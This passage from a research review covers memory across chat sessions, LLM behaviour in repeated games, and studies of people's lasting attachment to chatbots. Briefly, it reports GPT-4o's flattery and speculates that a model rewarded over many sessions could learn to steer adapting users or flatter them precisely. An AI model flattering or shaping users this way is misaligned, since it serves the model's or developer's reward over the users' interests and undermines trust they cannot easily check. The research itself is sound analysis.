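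Kim and colleagues scored each model on *precision*, the share of its inferences about the user's preference that were correct and relevant to the request, and *recall*, the share of the user's actual preference that it found. The best of the ten models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a precision of 49 per cent and a recall of 65 per cent. When they gave it only the relevant conversations, precision rose to 70 per cent and recall to 85 per cent, so much of the difficulty lay in identifying those conversations.

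More history made this harder. The histories averaged about 8,200 tokens, and performance generally fell as they got longer. Hao and colleagues found that success was lower with the full history than with no memory, and Mehri and colleagues found the same on medical problems. After 20 sessions, full transcripts in their test ran to about 21,700 tokens, compared with 216 for the notes. These models are all small or more than a year old, and newer ones may handle long records better. But a longer history doesn't necessarily help a system that can't identify which parts of it matter.

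Surprisingly, most models did better on histories in which the user had changed her mind, apparently because they gave extra weight to recent conversations and the latest preference was the right one. The same weighting would cause errors with someone whose most recent session was unusual.

The models had much less trouble acting on a preference once they knew it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's replies scored 7.2 out of 10 for satisfying the user's preference when the model had to infer it, and 9.6 when Kim and colleagues stated it. In MultiSessionCollab, stating the preferences had helped only a little. The two results are compatible, because in CUPID the model has to satisfy only one preference, while in MultiSessionCollab it has to satisfy three at once and solve a difficult problem correctly.

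### What a memory should keep

Kim and colleagues point out that recent AI assistants have long-term memories that let them record, recall and reason about earlier conversations. To imitate this, they had each model summarise the eight conversations and work from its summaries. The weakest model, Mistral 7B, improved from 29 to 42 on a combined measure of precision and recall, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 56 to 53. Summaries seem to help a model that can't find the evidence itself, but they also seem to leave out evidence that a more capable model would have found.

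What a memory system stores also matters. Mehri and colleagues compared their notes with Mem0, a widely known memory system that stores facts from conversations. With Llama 3.3 70B, Mem0 raised the success rate from 41.8 to 43.3 per cent, and the notes raised it to 46.4 per cent. One Mem0 entry repeated a point from an earlier answer, that it was important to evaluate communication with parents. A typical note recorded how the user liked to discuss things, in a narrative style and with several possible approaches.

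### Grudges and taking turns

Economic games are a simpler way to study how language models behave with one partner over many rounds. The model sees a record of the earlier rounds each time it chooses, so it has a perfect memory of them. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023), OpenAI's GPT-4 played a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with a partner that defected only in the first round, and GPT-4 never cooperated again even though the partner cooperated in every later round.

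GPT-4 defected throughout even when Akata and colleagues told it in advance that the partner would defect once and then cooperate, so it hadn't misunderstood the partner. Defecting earned it the most points and, because the number of rounds was fixed, was also what a selfish player should do in theory. But when they told it that the other player sometimes made mistakes, GPT-4 began cooperating again in the third round.

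GPT-4 also had trouble coordinating. In another game, two players do best by choosing the same option, but each prefers a different one, like a couple who want to spend the evening together but disagree about football or ballet. People often solve this by taking turns. GPT-4 did not adjust its choices to a partner that alternated, although it could predict what the partner would do. It did better when Akata and colleagues asked it to predict the partner's choice before making its own. In a later version published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, they added games with human players and still found that language models did well in games that reward self-interest.

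Other models have behaved differently. *Nicer Than Humans* (2024) found that Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 cooperated more in the repeated prisoner's dilemma than the students in Dal Bó and Fréchette's experiments. More reasoning doesn't necessarily make a model a better partner. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado compared models with and without explicit reasoning in six games of cooperation and punishment. The reasoning models cooperated less and did less to enforce norms, and in repeated games, groups with more of them earned less overall.

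These models are old, and their behaviour is a poor guide to that of current ones. The more lasting lesson is that a single sentence about the partner changed GPT-4's behaviour so much. A cross-session memory also consists of sentences about the partner, which the model reads before it acts. "The user gave me false information in March" and "the user made a mistake in March" could describe the same session but lead to very different later sessions. A system that keeps notes therefore has to learn how to describe a bad session as well as whether to record it.

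### Training with many kinds of partner

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to adapt to new partners. The networks could only play the prisoner's dilemma, in games of 100 rounds. In half of its games, each network played another network that was also learning. In the other half, its partner followed a randomly chosen fixed strategy, which set how likely the partner was to cooperate in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of a round. Nobody told the network which kind of partner it had, so it had to find out from the partner's moves.

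Models trained this way learned to cooperate with each other. Models trained only with other learners ended up defecting, as did models told at the start who their partner was. Cooperation therefore depended on both meeting varied partners and having to work out what each was like. This supports the idea behind the training loop, that gradual weight updates from many partners can teach a model to adapt quickly to one.

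Cooperation arose from exploitation, which is less reassuring. Weis and colleagues took a model that had learned to adapt to its partners, froze its weights and trained a second model against it. The second model learned to exploit the first by rewarding its cooperation just enough to keep it cooperating, while taking more than its share of the points. When two such exploiters played each other, each pushed the other to be more cooperative, and training strengthened the effect until both cooperated.

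A player that adapts can therefore be steered by its partner, and cooperation emerged because each player could steer the other. People adapt to chatbots too. If a developer trains a model over many sessions with users who adapt to it, and rewards it for something other than serving their interests, it could learn to shape them as the second model shaped the first. In the work of Williams and colleagues, simulated users had already rewarded a model for something similar within one or two turns. A user can push back by complaining or leaving, but only if she notices that the model is shaping her.

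### What simulated users never do

The simulated users in MultiSessionCollab never get bored or quit. Even after correcting the same assistant for nineteen sessions, they explain their preferences again in the twentieth. Hao and colleagues warn that such users may be unrealistically patient and formulaic. Mehri and colleagues add that real people often show their preferences without stating them and change them over time. Their simulator also struggled to act as a user on coding problems, so they left those out of the main test.

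A developer can easily program a simulated user to leave after three bad sessions, but knowing whether three is the right number, and for which users, is harder. A feeling of betrayal is even harder to simulate because it depends on what the user had come to expect. A preference for bullet points is the same in the first session and the twentieth, but an invented reference may matter more in the twentieth because the user has stopped checking.

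A user could state a preference in one sentence on the first day, but trust depends on what the assistant has done since. A system can satisfy every preference and still not deserve trust, and satisfying some preferences may make it less trustworthy. If a user's replies suggest that she prefers praise, a system that learns preferences well will flatter her more precisely than one that keeps no record of past sessions.

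Notes could record part of the relationship state as well as preferences. For example, an assistant might write that it gave a user the wrong date for a court hearing, that she found the mistake herself, and that it should now show her the source of every date. MultiSessionCollab neither trains nor tests for such notes, because its users don't trust an assistant less after it fails them. To reward such notes, a developer would have to score later sessions with people whose trust depended on earlier ones.

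### When the notes are wrong

A mistake saved to memory affects every later session, whereas other mistakes normally end with the conversation. Suppose a system has a 5 per cent chance of writing a false entry after each session and never removes one. The chance that its notes contain at least one false entry after *n* sessions is 1 − 0.95^*n*, which is 23 per cent after five sessions and 64 per cent after twenty.

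Actual error rates can be much higher. The small model that Hao and colleagues used to extract preferences found 97.5 per cent of those in its test data, but only 37.7 per cent of what it extracted was correct. They accepted this because a later step filters the entries. The filter matters because assistants that chose entries by relevance alone ran out of time in 44 per cent of sessions, far more often than assistants with no memory. In CUPID, Kim and colleagues examined 50 of DeepSeek-R1's worst answers and found that 86 per cent applied a preference from the wrong situation, while only 2 per cent invented one. A false entry may therefore state something true about the user but leave out when it applies.

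Some errors also go uncorrected because the user can't see their effects. Suppose a user on a train asks for a short answer, and the assistant records that she likes short answers. From then on it leaves out details. She doesn't know what she is missing, so she doesn't complain. A system that treats the lack of complaints as evidence that the entry is right then becomes more confident in it. A simulated user who wanted detail would have objected in the next session.

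The assistant could sometimes give her a longer answer and see how she reacts, or show her its notes and let her correct them. Either would probably fix a wrong note about how long she likes answers to be. A note such as "trusts my advice on contracts" is harder to check. She can say whether she trusts the advice, but she may be no better able than the assistant to judge whether it is good.

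## What studies of lasting human–AI relationships show

Developers usually train chatbots on what people like in brief, separate conversations, as Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. Yet some people talk with the same chatbot for months or years. If a chatbot trained this way can sustain a relationship, it must have learned some of the skill from the short conversations or from the letters and novels in its pretraining text.

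A relationship can also last for reasons that have little to do with the chatbot's skill. The user may be ready to become attached to almost anything that answers kindly, or the novelty may not have worn off yet. A chatbot is available at night, when friends are asleep. Disappointed users may also have left before researchers counted them.

### Early studies

The first long studies predate today's language models. In 2005, Timothy Bickmore and Rosalind Picard reported an experiment in which 101 people used an animated exercise adviser daily for a month. One version made small talk and showed sympathy, while the other talked only about exercise. After four weeks, people still liked and trusted the sociable version more and were more eager to keep using it.

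In a study published in 2021, Emmelyn Croes and Marjolijn Antheunis asked 118 people to talk seven times over three weeks with Mitsuku, a chatbot that worked from hand-written rules. The participants' sense of a developing relationship weakened as the conversations went on, and they ended with little feeling of friendship.

Marita Skjuve and colleagues followed 25 users of Replika, a companion app, for 12 weeks. Wu's *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) reports that their relationships generally formed gradually, though users differed a lot in how much they disclosed. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) adds that trust and disclosure deepened over time.

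Replika's users had chosen a companion chatbot, whereas Mitsuku's users talked with it because researchers asked them to. The programs also differed, so these two studies can't show whether the chatbot or the user explains their different results.

### Who is still there after a year

The longest of the recent studies, *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking with invented characters. Only 439 of them answered a follow-up survey about twelve months later. Of these, 331 still used chatbots and 108 had stopped.

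Three quarters of those who answered were still using the chatbot, but the other 743 people did not answer. The share of the original group still using it could therefore be anywhere from 28 per cent, if all 743 had stopped, to 91 per cent, if all had continued. People who lose interest in a chatbot probably lose interest in surveys about it too, so the true figure may well be closer to 28 per cent.

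Among the 331 people who continued, the relationship often became more personal. At the start, 173 of them described it in terms that included companionship, and a year later 217 did. People who had used chatbots more intensively at the start were more likely to continue, but people who had confided more were not, which counts somewhat against the idea that disclosure sustains these relationships.

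Some relationships with chatbots last a year, and some of those deepen. The survey can't show why, because people chose their own chatbots and how much to use them.

### Warm and cold versions of one chatbot

Kirk and colleagues ran a randomised trial that comes much closer to isolating the chatbot's own contribution. They found a pattern in the internal numbers of one language model, Llama 3.1 70B, that goes with seeking a relationship. Adding this pattern, called a steering vector, made the model joke, claim feelings and talk about itself, while subtracting it made the model formal and distant. They assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one of five versions, ranging from very cold to very warm. Participants talked with their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 89 per cent completed the study.

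People were randomly assigned to versions, so lonelier people could not choose the warmer ones. Every version was also equally available. The table shows the two warm versions' lead over the two cold ones, on scales from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Lead of the warm versions |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was, first session | 11 points |
| How engaging the chatbot was, twentieth session | 4 points |
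| How helpful it was, over the month | 0.2 points (could be chance) |
| Feeling understood | 10.3 points |
| Sadness when conversations ended | 6.0 points |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | 5.8 points |

A chatbot's manner affects how attached people become, and the effect can last a month. But the researchers set each version's warmth in advance and kept it the same for every user of that version. The finding is evidence that a general manner can keep people attached over many sessions, and weaker evidence that a chatbot can detect how a relationship is developing and respond to it.

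Warmth also increases closeness from the first meeting. *Psychologists pinpoint the conversational mechanisms that help humans bond with AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment by Alessia Telari and colleagues in which 163 people in Italy chatted with a language model for eight minutes. Participants felt closer to the chatbot when it had been instructed to be warm. In a second experiment, with 158 people, the chatbot asked either small-talk questions or personal ones adapted from Aron and colleagues' procedure. The personal questions increased closeness only indirectly, by prompting disclosures that the chatbot could respond to supportively. A developer could discover these effects by studying first conversations.

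In the trial, people liked the moderately warm version best and were put off by the warmest. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that they had become steadily warmer. The typical 2025 model was a little over halfway from the neutral version to the one people liked best. Training on brief conversations may have helped make models warmer.

### When the novelty wears off

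Novelty explains part of the warm versions' appeal. Participants' engagement ratings fell by 0.17 points per session for the warm versions and rose by 0.19 for the cold ones. If both trends continued in a straight line, the cold versions would catch up after about eleven more sessions, but the trial ended too early to test this. Trends in helpfulness ratings did not differ in this way. First impressions therefore exaggerated the long-term appeal of warmth, but participants still found the warm versions more engaging at the end of the four weeks.

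Attachment did not fade along with enjoyment. Sadness at the end of conversations rose by about 1.9 points a week, and rose faster with warmer versions of the chatbot, while feeling understood fell by 1.7 points a week. When the study ended, 44 per cent of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot. The odds of doing so were about twice those in a separate group who had only one conversation, although participants were not randomly assigned to the two groups.

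Kirk and colleagues compare this to addiction research, in which people can come to want something more while liking it less. About 23 per cent of participants showed that pattern, and they estimate that one more person would show it for every 23 given a warm version instead of a cold one. More commonly, in 45 per cent of participants, wanting and liking rose together. Most of the increase in sadness also came in the final week, when people were about to lose the chatbot, so it may not be a sign of dependence.

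Daily use can also become a habit without any relationship, so companies can't infer a bond from returning users alone. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a trial that assigned 183 people either to chat with an AI companion or to play word games every day for 21 days. Four weeks after the trial, the word games were more habit-forming than the companion.

The effect of constant availability is harder to assess because none of these trials compared a chatbot that was always available with one available only during office hours. Such a trial would be easy to run, and it could show how much people's attachment depends on being able to talk to the chatbot at night.

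### Users who are ready to attach

In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether people's attachment to one chatbot carries over to a new one. They first surveyed 303 users of Replika and Character.AI. They then invited those who could show more than a month of chat records to talk once a week with a new chatbot, Study Bot. Study Bot ran on GPT-4.1 and could read its earlier chats with the user. Its instructions told it little more than to be a companion, listen and keep its replies short. Of the 110 people who began, 84 took part in the fourth week.

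In the first week, people already rated Study Bot much as they rated their own companions. In the second week, the ratings moved further apart on 16 of 22 measures, but they began to converge again from the third week. People's feelings about their own companions strongly predicted their feelings about Study Bot.

Study Bot's high ratings after one conversation are hard to attribute to its skill. Users probably expected it to be like the companions they knew, and were disappointed in the second week when it wasn't. The later recovery in ratings might show a relationship forming, but it could also reflect dropout, since 26 people had left by the fourth week and the least impressed may have been among them. In week four, users still rated the intensity of their relationship with Study Bot 0.81 points lower on a seven-point scale than with their own companion, perhaps because a bond that strong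 takes longer to form.

Everyone in this study had already become attached to a chatbot or had at least kept using one. To separate the user's readiness to bond from the chatbot's skill, researchers would need to give the same chatbot to people who had never wanted a companion. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), at MIT and OpenAI, came closer to this in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. They asked 981 people, more than 70 per cent of whom had never used a companion chatbot, to talk with ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. After the first week, emotional dependence averaged only 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5. People who had used companion chatbots before ended the month more dependent than the other participants.

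This is consistent with most people forming little attachment to a general-purpose chatbot in a month and a minority forming much more. People's circumstances may matter as well as their character. *The User-In-Context Framework* cites a study by Tianling Xie and Iryna Pentina which found that distressed and isolated people could become attached to Replika when it gave them emotional support.

### Being remembered

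Kirk and colleagues also tested whether a relationship with a chatbot depends on shared history, by randomly giving some participants a chatbot that could read their earlier conversations. Participants clearly noticed, rating its memory at 83.6 out of 100, compared with 33.0 for the version without access. But memory made no measurable difference to how much they liked the chatbot, how engaging they found it or how their mental health changed. It moved them only about three points towards seeing the chatbot as a friend instead of a tool.

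A smaller study, *Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points* (Sumida, Saeki and colleagues, 2026), suggests a reason. Twenty-four students talked for about five minutes a day, over ten sessions, with InteLLA, a voice agent that looked up earlier conversations as it spoke. After each session, the students rated how familiar InteLLA felt, how comfortable they were disclosing things, how well it remembered them, how good the conversation was and how much they enjoyed it.

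Only comfort with disclosure grew reliably, by about 0.7 points on a seven-point scale over the ten sessions. When InteLLA seemed to remember a student well, the student tended to be more comfortable disclosing things in the next session and to enjoy it more. The influence seemed to run both ways, since a student who had enjoyed a session also tended to rate InteLLA's memory more highly in the next one. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people also thought warm chatbots knew them better, even when those chatbots had no memory.

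The feeling of being remembered is therefore partly a result of liking the chatbot, and a developer can produce some of that feeling without storing anything. This doesn't show that real memory is useless, because a month of ten-minute chats, half of them about British politics, may give a chatbot little worth remembering.

An AI's memory lapses may affect a relationship more than what it remembers. One student said that after InteLLA forgot her cat's name and repeated old questions, she stopped trying to build a relationship with it and used it to practise speaking instead, though a record of her sessions would still have shown her as a returning user.

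Sumida and colleagues looked for other sudden changes of this kind, calling a large drop in a rating between sessions a crash and a large rise a surge. Enjoyment ratings later recovered after 11 of 21 crashes, while 21 of 28 surges lasted. They then tried to detect crashes and surges from the students' words, voices and faces. Their models scored an average of 0.14 for crashes and 0.22 for surges across the five ratings, compared with about 0.13 and 0.17 for random guessing. The models had few students to learn from, but the result suggests that a system could easily miss the session in which a user gives up on it.

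### The protests over GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. Users objected, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o. It retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice, and the protests grew again. Wu collected 61,846 public #keep4o posts from 6,270 accounts, covering August 2025 to March 2026. About 23,000 of the posts gave a reason for keeping the model, and a post could count towards two reasons.

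| Reason for keeping GPT-4o | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support and continuity of the relationship | 36.7% |
| Style and quality of its replies | 30.6% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29.2% |
| No equivalent substitute | 28.2% |
| Wider social or ethical concerns | 25.2% |
| Personal support and a history of working together | 11.4% |

The protesters were attached to one of several models that OpenAI offered. A developer can give a new model an old model's notes about a user, but the way the old model replied depends on its weights. Many users evidently felt that the new model was a different partner. Relatively few mentioned their own history with GPT-4o, although the first category in the table may include some of that history. Cross-session memory alone may therefore not be enough to carry a relationship from one model to the next.

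A model with no special training for companionship also seems able to attract strong loyalty. This is some evidence of skill, but some users may have missed GPT-4o because it listened well, and others because it flattered them. OpenAI had to correct the model's flattery in April 2025, and later listed a reduction in unhealthy emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements.

The posts can't show how common such attachment is. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, and those who changed models without regret had no reason to use the hashtag. The average account posted almost ten times, so there were far fewer protesters than posts. Estimates of how many protesters were attached also vary widely. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) found signs of a personal bond in 27 per cent of 1,482 posts. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), which covered the first days after the August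 removal, found the language of attachment in 78 per cent of Japanese posts and 38 per cent of English ones. Both groups had used the same model, so a difference that large probably reflects the users, or the way people write about loss in each language.

### Attachment, trust and benefit

Studies of companion chatbots mostly measure attachment and use, which don't establish whether people have good reason to trust the chatbot or are better off for using it. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, Fang and colleagues found that people who trusted ChatGPT more were also more emotionally dependent on it at the end. They measured trust with a questionnaire, which shows how much people trusted ChatGPT but not whether they were right to.

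Research on advice comes closer to measuring calibrated trust. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports experiments in which people repeatedly received advice from language models of varying quality. When participants were not told whether the advice was right, it changed unsure participants' minds 89 per cent of the time in the final trials and confident participants' minds 44 per cent of the time. Reliance fell to about chance only among people who were very confident at the start and learned that the model was consistently unhelpful.

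The paper also considers whether models are especially good at winning trust over repeated conversations. Models that gave helpful advice, with feedback, persuaded people 67 per cent of the time, but this may only reflect the value of good advice combined with the persuasiveness that models show from the start. Helpful human advisers persuaded people less often than models whose advice was mixed. These results suggest that people readily trust models and are slow to correct that trust.

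Studies of work suggest the same, though less firmly. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) describes a field study in which logistics professionals came to trust an AI system more over time even though they recognised its flaws. Their growing trust could have been well calibrated if the flaws were minor and the professionals knew where to expect them. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) surveyed people three times about using AI to solve problems, and suggests that their trust on complex technical tasks may have drifted towards over-reliance.

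There is little evidence of benefits. After four weeks, Kirk and colleagues found no difference in emotional or social health between people who used warm chatbots and those who used cold ones. People assigned to discuss personal matters ended with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those assigned to discuss politics. The trial with word games found no overall effect on loneliness or relationships.

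In the MIT and OpenAI trial, heavier users ended the month lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot, and spending less time with other people. But participants chose how long to talk beyond the required five minutes, and some may have talked more because their month was going badly. Loneliness fell slightly on average. Since everyone used ChatGPT, the time of year could explain that decrease just as easily as the chatbot could.

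The trial randomly assigned people to text or voice, and to different topics. People with the more expressive voice talked for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for those who typed. Yet they were less dependent than people who typed for the same amount of time, so minutes of use are a poor measure of attachment. People assigned personal topics were less dependent than those who could talk about anything they liked. But Kirk and colleagues found that personal topics increased reliance compared with politics. The two trials used different questions and comparison groups, so it is unclear whether their results conflict.

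In a year-long study, Zhang and colleagues found that people who stayed more engaged with chatbots saw others in person less and had lower well-being. The links were weak, and the second survey measured engagement, in-person contact and well-being at the same time. So chatbots may have taken the place of friends, or people who had lost touch with friends may have turned to chatbots.

### Serious failures and conflicting interests

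Friends find out how far they can rely on each other when one badly lets the other down or when their interests conflict. None of these long studies set out to test either. Forgetting a cat's name is a small failure, and the students who talked with InteLLA had agreed to ten sessions whatever happened. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) reports that OpenAI paid participants in its trial with MIT $100 for completing it, so their return each day is weak evidence that they forgave the chatbot's failures.

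Researchers can't ethically make a chatbot ruin someone's visa application to study whether that person forgives it. They could instead follow many users until real failures occurred, keeping records of how much each had relied on the chatbot beforehand. They would also need to know how reliable the chatbot was afterwards, since quickly trusting a chatbot that is still careless doesn't repair the relationship.

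Conflicts of interest would be easier to study. A companion app earns more if a user keeps subscribing, but she might be better off cancelling and joining a choir. Researchers could compare what different chatbots advise her to do, and whether she still trusts them after learning how the company makes money. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, players learn most about their partners from rounds in which the partner could have gained by cheating. A year of pleasant conversations with a chatbot may include no comparable test, or none that the user could recognise.
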